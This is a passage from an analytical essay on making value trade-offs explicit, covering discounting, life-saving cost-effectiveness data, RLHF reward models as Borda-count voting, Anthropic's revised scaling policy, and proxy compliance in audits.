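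If an option counts as better only when it wins across the whole range, people have a reason to exaggerate. An official who wanted to block a long-term project could insist that 10% was a reasonable discount rate, and the project would then fail at the top of the range. *The Last Vote* acknowledges a similar weakness in its system for combining the weights of different groups. The system assumes rational behaviour and may not account for strategic manipulation and differences in power.

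Formalising narrows some disputes because they were never about values. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that people with the same values can disagree because nobody has the time or information to consider everything. One person may consider many groups, while another considers fewer but follows the consequences further. The argument is theoretical, but discounting provides a clear example. If a harm continues at the same level for ever, the years after the first century make up 25% of its present value at Stern's discount rate and only about 1% at Nordhaus's. Two people who share Stern's values will reach very different totals if one of them stops counting after 100 years. A shared formula that states where the calculation ends would expose the mistake.

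### Refining values until a conflict disappears

People in a dispute usually describe their options roughly, and a more detailed description sometimes reveals an option that everyone prefers. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. If they can only divide it, one person's gain is the other's loss. When they talk about what they want it for, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

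Something similar might happen when the riverside city chooses between the storm barrier and the buy-out of the lowest streets. A resident scores each option on safety and on keeping the neighbourhood together. The buy-out seems safer but worse for the neighbourhood, so she faces a dilemma. She then considers two ways of carrying out the buy-out that she had not distinguished before.

| Option | Safety | Neighbourhood |
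|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 6 | 5 |
| Buy-out, as first described | 8 | 3 |
| Buy-out, families scattered across the city | 7 | 0 |
| Buy-out, whole street rebuilt on higher ground | 9 | 6 |

Her original scores for the buy-out were the averages of the two versions' scores. Rebuilding the street together beats every other option on both values, so she can choose it without deciding how much community to give up for safety. If closer study had given the two versions scores of (7, 2) and (9, 4), the averages would have been the same, but the dilemma would have remained because neither version would have beaten the barrier on both values.

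London and Mohseni prove a theorem about such cases. It concerns someone choosing between two options, each better on one of two values, who is uncertain what a closer look will reveal. If her uncertainty includes an open region of outcomes in which one refined version is the best option on both values, refining the option has a positive probability of resolving the dilemma, whatever weights she might have given the two values. An open region contains a range of possible scores, so the good outcome does not depend on one exact combination.

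The theorem relies heavily on this condition, which already assumes that such an outcome is possible. The theorem does not show that the outcome is likely, and a one-in-a-million chance would satisfy the condition. London and Mohseni consider the condition mild, because it fails only if the person is certain that no such version exists, and they emphasise that success is not guaranteed. In some disputes, people can be nearly certain that none exists. If two patients will each die without the same liver, and surgeons cannot split it, describing the options in more detail will not save both. Refining also takes time, and the paper recommends stopping when another round is not expected to be worth it.

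The paper also applies the idea to two parties bargaining under a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, in which they choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains. They may discover that what they were dividing has two parts, which they value in different proportions. Each can then take more of the part they care about more, as the arborist and baker did. On this account, looking closer helps most when the parties have very different priorities, and gains them nothing if they value the parts in the same proportions.

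The proof of this second result relies on the claim that neither party's payoff under Nash's rule can fall when more deals become possible. That is not true in general, and the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975 partly for this reason. The orange example is sound, but the general result about bargaining needs further argument.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

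Discussion can make a disagreement easier to resolve even if people keep their favourite options. In the earlier example, three residents' votes on raised dikes, a storm barrier and a buy-out produced a cycle. The options can be arranged in a line, with the barrier between dikes and the buy-out. The third resident ranked the buy-out first, dikes second and the barrier last, so she preferred both ends to the middle. If discussion convinces her that the barrier is closer to what she wants than dikes are, she will rank it second. The cycle then disappears and the barrier beats each alternative by two votes to one, although the residents still have three different favourites.

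Political scientists call rankings single-peaked when each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as in the vote on NICE's threshold. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, Christian List and colleagues (2013) tested whether rankings moved closer to this pattern in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. The participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked afterwards, especially on issues that had received less public attention, but agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

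In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer call this kind of agreement "meta-consensus". People may accept each other's values as legitimate, accept disputed factual claims as credible, or agree on the set of options, and still want different outcomes. The discounting surveys found almost the reverse, since many experts could accept the same rate while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Meta-consensus may last longer when circumstances change, because people who accept each other's reasons have a basis for deciding the next case.

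This evidence supports formalising only indirectly, because a deliberative poll is not a formal framework. A framework can give people a common list of options and values to discuss, which may help them agree on the dimension along which they differ. But a council that fixes the list before the discussion may prevent residents from finding the dimension that matters most to them.

### People who reject the formula

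All of these ways of narrowing a dispute require people to accept that the framework addresses a sensible question. Some of the philosophers who answered Nesje and colleagues did not. One distinguished wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, from other effects on them, and held that a wrongful harm is no less important when its victims are wealthier. In the Ramsey rule, this amounts to setting η at zero for some kinds of damage and above zero for others. Another wanted to replace discount rates with a sustainability index that prioritises environmental conditions and natural resources. A wider choice of rates would not address these objections. Others objected to the procedure, including one who thought that no group of experts was qualified to make such judgements and that people should settle the discount rate through political deliberation.

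A framework with a different structure might accommodate some of them. One economist who answered Drupp and colleagues suggested setting physical limits on development for reasons of justice, and using a discount rate only to choose among paths within those limits. A philosopher who believes the present has no right to impose serious harm on the future could accept this, because no discount rate could then justify crossing a limit. Someone with Nordhaus's views could accept it too if the limits were loose enough to leave most decisions to discounting. But the two could want different limits, so they would still have to agree on how much warming to allow.

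## Why prefer an explicit commitment to a hidden one?

Even if people never agree on how much warming to allow, governments will adopt climate policies, and each policy will trade present costs against future harm. Defenders of formal frameworks think governments should at least write that trade-off down. Their argument, the explicitness reply, is that stated, auditable commitments are better than unstated ones even if a disagreement about values survives formalising.

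Defenders of explicit commitments give four independent reasons. An unwritten judgement is no more neutral than a written one. Written values help separate offices decide consistently. Anyone can vary a stated number to see what a verdict depends on. Stating a trade-off makes it harder for officials to avoid answering for it.

### The informal alternative is a judgement too

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes that governments judge progress by whether people gain lasting capabilities to flourish, as well as by output. Critics could call this paternalistic, because it builds a view of the good life into the measure of progress. Ruan answers that satisfying people's existing preferences is not neutral either, since it favours those who already own the most and takes as given the institutions that shaped those preferences. Ruan says the relevant comparison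 is "between explicit, contestable value judgments and implicit, privately controlled ones".

When a family stops looking after a grandmother and pays a company to do it, gross domestic product (GDP) rises, even if she is no better cared for. An extra pound of output also adds the same amount to GDP whoever receives it. A minister who aims only for GDP growth has therefore taken a position on unpaid care and on inequality, perhaps without considering either.

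GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, states its moral weights for a similar reason. It estimates that distributing malaria nets averts the death of one child under five for about $7,000. Suppose another charity could double a poor person's income for a year with $700. A donor with $7,000 has to choose between saving one child's life and doubling ten people's incomes for a year, and will favour one of them whether or not anyone writes down a weight.

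A decision made without a formula still depends on values. But Ruan's comparison changes both how explicit a judgement is and who controls it. A company can publish a safety threshold that nobody outside the company can change, which makes the judgement explicit but privately controlled. A council can debate flood plans in open session and vote without ever naming a weight, which leaves the trade-off implicit but under public control. Replacing that debate with a consultant's spreadsheet would make the values more explicit but reduce public control over them. Ruan wants both disclosure of the weights and democratic control over them, but the case for democratic control does not follow from the case for disclosure.

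### What inconsistency costs

When separate offices make informal judgements, they can value the same thing very differently. Suppose one ministry pays €5 million to save a year of life, while another turns down programmes that would save a year for €50,000. Moving €5 million from the first ministry to the second would lose one year of life and save a hundred. People can welcome this without agreeing on what a year of life is worth, provided they want more years saved and nothing else of value changes.

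*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, looked for such gaps in the United States by collecting published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on benzene. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost also differed greatly between fields.

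| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research, then estimated what the inconsistency cost. They had national figures for 185 of the measures. According to Tengs's later report for NCPA, an American think tank, these cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first could have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham put the difference at 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. This saving exceeds the original $21.4 billion because some measures save more money than they cost.

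In one example from the report, controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them were not screened. By these figures, moving $45,000 from the plants to the screening would have added about 190 years to the children's lives, while the people near the plants would have lost about three days of life in total.

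In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the legal scholar Heinzerling (2002) found serious faults in the data. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the government had never put 79 of those into effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect. No agency had even proposed the most expensive measure in the larger study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life. Tengs said the estimate counted only 20 of the 185 measures as wholly unimplemented, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental rules that never took effect as partly or fully in place. She explained that, according to experts, firms might have taken some of these steps anyway. Heinzerling thought this implausible for steps that cost firms so much.

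She also found that the list included the phosphorus plant controls five times. Controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared twice in the larger study, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life, because two analysts had disagreed. Some of the apparent inconsistency in policy therefore came from disagreement between analysts. *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (Tengs, 2002) addressed each criticism.

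These faults make the figure of 60,200 lives unreliable, but some differences in cost-effectiveness remain. Heart transplants cost $158,000 per year of life saved, nearly 700 times as much as the sickle cell programme, and American hospitals were providing both.

Heinzerling's other criticisms concern values. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life, so saving an old person counted for less than saving a young one, and preventing non-fatal illnesses or protecting wildlife got no credit. They also discounted future years at 5%, which reduces the last of a 35-year-old's 42 remaining years to about an eighth of a year. Cancer usually appears late in life and long after exposure, so counting years of life and discounting them both lowered the score of toxin controls.

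Spending that looks inconsistent on one metric may be consistent on several, which complicates the argument from consistency. A voter might want the government to spend more on a risk that a factory imposes on its neighbours than on one that people choose for themselves. Her preferred spending would look wasteful if measured only in years of life, even though she applied the same principle throughout. Consistency can also spread errors. If ministries share a price for a year of life that is far too low, they all make the same mistake, whereas separate informal judgements may at least err in different directions.

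### Changing a number to see what happens

An auditor can also test whether a verdict depends on an explicit parameter by changing the parameter and recalculating. In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) want AI systems to support this kind of test. In one of their examples, a medical chatbot can give a patient a prognosis bluntly or present the same facts more gently. Its designers state how much credence they give to each of several moral theories, and the chatbot chooses the response with the highest credence-weighted score.

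Hughes and Nguyen note that changing the credences in two theories from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% can reverse the choice. They give no scores, but the following made-up scores have this effect.

| | Blunt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Theory that emphasises frankness | 6 | 4 |
| Theory that emphasises kindness | 0 | 8 |
| Total at 90% frankness, 10% kindness | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Total at 70% frankness, 30% kindness | 4.2 | 5.2 |

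An auditor could work out that the choice changes when the credence in frankness falls below 80%. Two designers with credences of 85% and 95% would then know that their disagreement doesn't affect the choice in this case.

But the experiment tests only what the auditor thinks to vary. The kindness theory has a large effect here because its scores are eight points apart, while the frankness theory's are only two apart. Hughes and Nguyen provisionally suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the permitted responses. With two responses, each theory then gives its favourite 1 and the other 0, so the blunt response wins at 70% as well as at 90%. The choice of scale matters more than the credences. Hughes and Nguyen require designers to fix the scale in advance and record it, so an auditor could discover this. If the designers had treated the scale as a technical detail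 and left it out of the record, the auditor would have concluded that the credences decided everything.

The same kind of test can help separate factual disputes from normative ones. Hughes and Nguyen would rerun a conflict between values with better evidence and narrower uncertainty. If the conflict disappears, engineers should fix the measurement. If it persists, the people who govern the system should settle it with an explicit rule.

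They also propose treating a case as incommensurable when a tiny change in the weights reverses the choice. The system should then disclose that the values do not settle the matter, and offer a few options or refer the case to someone else. That is a sensible precaution, but the test cannot distinguish incommensurable options from nearly equal ones. If a resident is certain that her weight on benefit is 0.57, flood plans A and B score almost the same for her, and a tiny change in the weight reverses their order. She can compare the plans without difficulty and thinks it hardly matters which one the city builds.

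### Answering for a trade-off

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail does not have to say how much risk would have been acceptable. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that this vagueness makes discrimination by people hard to detect. An algorithm has a stated objective and a record of the data behind it, and investigators can examine both if the law requires developers to keep them. The paper adds that because algorithms are specific, they make trade-offs between values visible. ProPublica could count false flags by race only because COMPAS had recorded a score for every defendant.

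*"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* (2020), by Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller, notes that someone has to specify what a machine learning system should optimise. It argues that if governments must also explain such systems, policymakers will have to be more explicit about their objectives, and so about trade-offs they could previously leave obscure. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe and colleagues, describes computing as a "formalizer" that changes how people understand a social problem by requiring an explicit definition of it. The paper also warns of risks, and a definition that makes one part of a problem precise can draw attention away from the rest.

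The dispute over life-saving measures shows why it matters whether an assumption is stated. Tengs and Graham stated their 5% discount rate, so Heinzerling could calculate how much it discounted a future year of life and argue against it. They did not state which measures they had counted as implemented. Heinzerling asked them, got no answer, and could infer only part of this information from Tengs's later testimony.

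The case also shows that making assumptions explicit may change little. Graham had described the lives lost through inconsistent spending as "statistical murder", and in 2001 President Bush nominated him to run the White House office that reviews major federal regulations. Heinzerling submitted her criticisms to the Senate committee considering the nomination. Thirty-seven senators voted against Graham, more than opposed any of Bush's other nominees in health, safety and the environment, but the Senate confirmed him. Explicit assumptions gave his critics something definite to object to, but did not give them the power to change the outcome. Coyle and Weller themselves thought that explaining an algorithm would often achieve little unless the organisation using it was already trustworthy and accountable.

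### An election that nobody called

Judges and ministers may not disclose the trade-offs they make. In many AI systems, the trade-offs result from training, and even the developers may not know what they are.

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The standard reward model assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

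$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

where r is the score. The further a's score is above b's, the more likely people are to choose a. The formula treats the raters as one person who is sometimes inconsistent. In reality, raters may disagree because they hold different values, and the model never learns who made which comparison.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure combines the raters' views by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each answer earns a point whenever a rater prefers it to another answer, and the answers with the most points get the highest scores. This happens because the formula, when it fits the data as well as possible, correctly predicts each answer's total number of wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answers with more wins must have higher scores.

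Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. If every rater compares every pair, the results are:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Answer B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. Fitting the formula to these votes puts B's score about 0.3 above A's. The model then predicts that a rater will choose A over B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

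*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same example, with colours instead of answers, and finds the result counterintuitive. But the result can be defended, because every rater puts B first or second, while two of the five put A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that the Borda count favours this kind of consensus candidate. People could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should give the answer that most raters prefer or the one that nobody much dislikes. A developer who uses the standard formula has chosen the second, perhaps without realising it.

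The rule also gives influence to people who would not expect to have it. C is nobody's favourite, but if the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A beats B by three votes to two, so whoever selects the answers to compare can change the winner. Dishonest raters can also change it. If the three who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's count falls to 4, C's rises to 5, and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

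Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose the information leaves each of 80 wealthy students one unit worse off and each of 20 poor students 20 units better off. The net gain is 320 units, but the answer without the information wins 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

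Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case where the hidden difference lay in the instructions to the raters. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

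| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious model of disagreement | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Training a model on both halves in effect sets a weight between helpfulness and safety, which depends partly on the mix of data. For the last row, they trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices, with a small loss of helpfulness. The result is good evidence that representing a conflict openly can improve a system, although the experiment tested reward models, not finished chatbots. Judging answers by their lowest estimated scores is also a value judgement, but here a developer has to make it deliberately.

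Later research extends the result to other training methods. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that two popular methods of this kind are equivalent to the standard method in a simplified setting where nothing keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that removing the reward model does not supply a theory of whose preferences count.

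However, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. In practice, developers have few comparisons for each prompt, and their models have to generalise from one prompt to another, so a chatbot may not follow any recognisable voting rule.

Developers who know about the Borda count can choose a different rule, but no alternative is obviously neutral. Majority rule can produce a cycle, as it did when three residents ranked the dikes, the barrier and the buy-out. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general assumptions about preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that represents groups of raters in proportion to their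 size, which would suit someone who thinks minorities should sometimes get their way. Wu and Bodhwani accept that merging views into one score can be useful when a system has to choose a single action. A developer who merges them can at least state the rule and hear objections to it.

### Does everyone use a single scale anyway?

A reward model assigns a score to every answer, so its hidden scale exists. Some defenders of formal frameworks claim that everyone puts all their values on a single scale, because every choice implies an exchange rate between values. If so, writing the weights down would add nothing to what people already do.

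*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews theorems showing that a single utility scale can represent someone's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Another, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If preferences break these axioms, no such scale represents them.

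American decisions about life-saving measures seem inconsistent. If the government paid for controls at phosphorus plants only to save lives, it valued a year of life at $5.4 million or more. If it left a fifth of black newborns unscreened because screening cost too much, it valued a year at less than $236. No single value for a year of life fits both decisions. This is a problem for anyone who argues both that informal decisions are inconsistent and that making them explicit reveals the weights behind them, because evidence of the inconsistency is also evidence that there is no consistent set of weights to reveal.

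Someone defending the claim that everyone scalarises could add more values until the government's decisions fit. Perhaps it cared more about industrial risks than natural ones, or more about lawsuits than either. But an analyst with enough freedom to add values can fit a scale to anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function explains this by giving apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both fit what happened, but the second doesn't help us predict what the person will buy tomorrow or criticise what they bought today. So the claim that everyone scalarises is sometimes false if it means that people have stable weights, and true but uninformative if any scale that fits past behaviour will do.

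People may also have gaps in their preferences without being inconsistent, like the resident who faced a hard choice between the storm barrier and the buy-out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such incomplete preferences in people. On their account, people first evaluate options by separate standards and then try to weigh those standards against each other, which may leave some options unranked.

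Defenders might answer that others can exploit such gaps. The resident still had no preference between the barrier and the buy-out when the barrier became €100,000 cheaper. She might therefore trade the cheaper barrier for the buy-out, then the buy-out for the original barrier, and end up with a worse plan than the one she began with. But she can avoid this without a complete set of weights if she remembers which options she has given up and refuses anything worse than one of them.

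Formalising can therefore either disclose a commitment or create one. When a reward model already ranks every answer, stating its rule explicitly discloses an existing commitment. When a council has decided case by case, without stable weights, adopting a formula creates a commitment that nobody held before. The new commitment may still be worth having, for example if it gets more newborns screened. But the council has to justify a price of €50,000 for a year of life as a new policy, not as a record of what it had always believed. It owes that justification to residents who may never have agreed that a year of life should have a price.

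## When does an explicit commitment fail to help?

A council can publish the price it puts on a year of life without giving residents the power to change it. Officials may also start pursuing the published number for its own sake, and people who accepted a vague policy may refuse an exact one. Defenders of explicit commitments can answer each worry, but some answers are much better than others.

### A pledge that its author could rewrite

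In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that defined a scale of safety levels and required stricter precautions before training or releasing models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

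The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the policy, a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but a footnote gave the company more flexibility. It could lower those safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent precautions. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

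Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the general pledge. It recommends strict precautions for the whole industry but states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to maintain its existing protections and publish regular risk reports, but its promise to delay highly capable models now depends on its competitors.

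| Situation when precautions are not ready | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches their precautions |
| A close rival has weak precautions | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

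The last row is the case where people outside the company might most want a pause, but where a pause by one company might achieve the least.

Two other design choices changed. In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The 2026 policy refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and gives no figures. Earlier versions aimed to keep risk below an acceptable level, whereas the company now has to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. In the schema's terms, Anthropic has moved part of a constraint into the weighted sum.

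Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote the policy because of what it had learned. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold. But once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some precautions for future models looked impossible for one company to take alone. For example, RAND, an American research institute, had judged that nobody could yet meet its highest standard for protecting a model from theft. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the future safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

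Anthropic's main argument is that if careful developers pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones will set the pace. This is partly a forecast about rivals, which evidence could support or undermine, but it is also partly normative. Suppose each of four developers adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that 1.5 of the 2 points would remain if it stopped, and if all four continue for that reason, the total stays at 2. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and wants governments to solve it. But someone who believes, roughly as Anthropic did in 2023, that no company may impose a serious risk on others, whatever its rivals do, will conclude that each of the four ought to stop now.

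Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety pledges worthless. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always called the policy a document it would revise. But a pledge is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, and an author who can revise it at that point has promised much less than the wording suggests.

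The written policy made the change easy to see, because anyone could compare the versions, as GovAI did in its outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The change was harder to contest. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Staff can report breaches of the policy, but a company commits no breach if it rewrites a rule before acting against it. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but only with the main procedures. People who would suffer in a catastrophe can complain, stop buying the product or lobby for a law, but they have no vote on the policy.

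Later amendments strengthened the outside check a little. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Another amendment that month confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, but this adds no commitment that outsiders can hold the company to, since any company is free to pause.

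Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, observes that disclosure does not by itself transfer authority. People need "procedural standing", the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system as well as supply data to it. Even extensive consultation can fall short of this. In one of Mushkani's cases, 30 community organisations took part over two years in a project to train a model that generates pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. The training method needed a preferred and a rejected picture in each pair, so the researchers used a majority vote to combine judgements on several criteria into one. When people compared the finished model's pictures with the original model's, they favoured the new ones more often but also gave many neutral answers. A neutral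 answer might mean that the trade-offs balanced, that the picture showed too little, or that people disagreed, but a method that learns only from preferred and rejected pictures cannot represent such an answer.

The best defence of Anthropic's policy is a comparison with a company that never published one, which could abandon its private intentions without anyone knowing. Anthropic's critics could quote the words it had dropped, and legislators can copy a published pledge into a law that the company cannot amend. But publishing the pledge could not give anyone the authority to enforce it, and may have done some harm if anyone opposed regulation because they trusted the company's word.

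### Compliance that leaves the harm in place

A company can also keep every published commitment and still do little about the harm those commitments were meant to address. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) build a model in which this is the rational choice. A vendor selling an AI system to an organisation decides how open to be about the system and how much to spend on making it safe. The buyer sees these choices and decides how closely to monitor the system. If the system causes harm and someone can produce evidence, the vendor pays a penalty.

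Buyers demand a minimum level of openness, such as a set of documents and test results. The vendor provides only this minimum, because more openness would cost money and make harm easier to prove. How much the vendor spends on safety depends on how likely it is to be caught. A buyer that has built its work around the system can't easily leave, so it has less use for evidence of harm and monitors less, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent harm.

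In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. Safety work lowers that chance by

$$H + \Delta, \qquad\text{where}\quad H = 1-\frac{\exp(-t-m)}{1+m}$$

up to the full 60 points. Here t is the vendor's openness, m is the buyer's monitoring, and Δ is the strength of independent audits that the vendor cannot restrict. The minimum openness is 0.2 throughout.

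| Setting | Openness | Monitoring | Reduction in chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch vendor, no audits | 0.2 | 0.03 | 23 points | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no audits | 0.2 | 0.10 | 33 points | 27% |
| Easier to switch, strong audits | 0.2 | 0 | 60 points | 0% |

The vendor is equally open in all three rows, so a regulator who checked only openness could not tell a system with a 37% chance of harm from one with none. Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because there is no harm left to find. Weaker audits than the example assumes would also remove the remaining risk. With openness at 0.2 and no monitoring, H is 0.18, so a Δ of 0.42 is enough.

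The figures are invented, and the model leaves out reputation, competition and any concern the vendor might have for the people it could harm. It explains how harm can persist alongside good paperwork, but not how often this happens.

A study of American crime laboratories found a similar gap in real audits. Laboratories use software to analyse complex DNA samples, including mixtures from several people, and to compare how well the evidence fits the claim that a suspect contributed DNA with how well it fits other explanations. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for those tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examined five published test reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant, yet fell short of the standard's own aims at every stage.

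One aim is to set limits on the software's use, based on where it fails. For example, it might be reliable for mixtures from three people but not from five. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details outsiders would need to check their claims.

Federal courts in two cases excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, the court treated the software's compliance with published standards as a reason to admit its results. A defendant may be worse off under a weak standard than under none, because the judge may take compliance as a sign of quality.

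Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording, which leaves terms undefined and tells laboratories to "consider" or "address" certain matters. A laboratory can do that with little or no testing. Defenders of explicit commitments can fairly cite this case, since the standard failed where it was vague, and five public reports are too few to show what most laboratories do. But the vagueness suited the laboratories, which wanted flexibility, and Jin and colleagues recommend that people other than the intended users help write such standards.

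Even precise wording would leave some questions to judgement. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026) distinguishes checking that a process followed its protocol from judging whether the decision was wise. An auditor can confirm that a laboratory ran a hundred tests, but someone must still judge whether a hundred is enough to help send a person to prison, and the standard was meant to make that kind of judgement less necessary.

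### When people start to want the number

Burnat and Davidson's vendor pursues the visible target because it pays. In *Value Capture* (2024), C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simple, usually numerical versions of them and comes to reason with those instead. For example, someone who takes up walking for her health buys a step counter and ends up caring about steps, so she may walk on an injured ankle to reach 10,000.

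Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers, but he worries that a person will let an institution decide what she cares about, using a metric it designed for other purposes. He draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into rankings of American law schools. Schools could once differ in what they tried to be good at, and applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, whereas a single ranking gives every applicant the same answer.

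Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith measured part of this effect in *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013). The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American colleges by combining several metrics with fixed weights. When it listed colleges by rank, rising one place increased a college's applications by about 1%. When it listed them alphabetically and left readers to work out the ranks from the quality data and an explanation of the method, rank had no detectable effect on applications.

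This shows that a published total changes choices, but not that it changes values, because students may have used the ranking as a convenient summary of things they already wanted. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, bears more directly on values. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, and late arrivals roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, late arrivals did not fall back. One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy, and that removing the fine did not restore the obligation. Another is that parents learned from the fine how little would happen to them if they were late.

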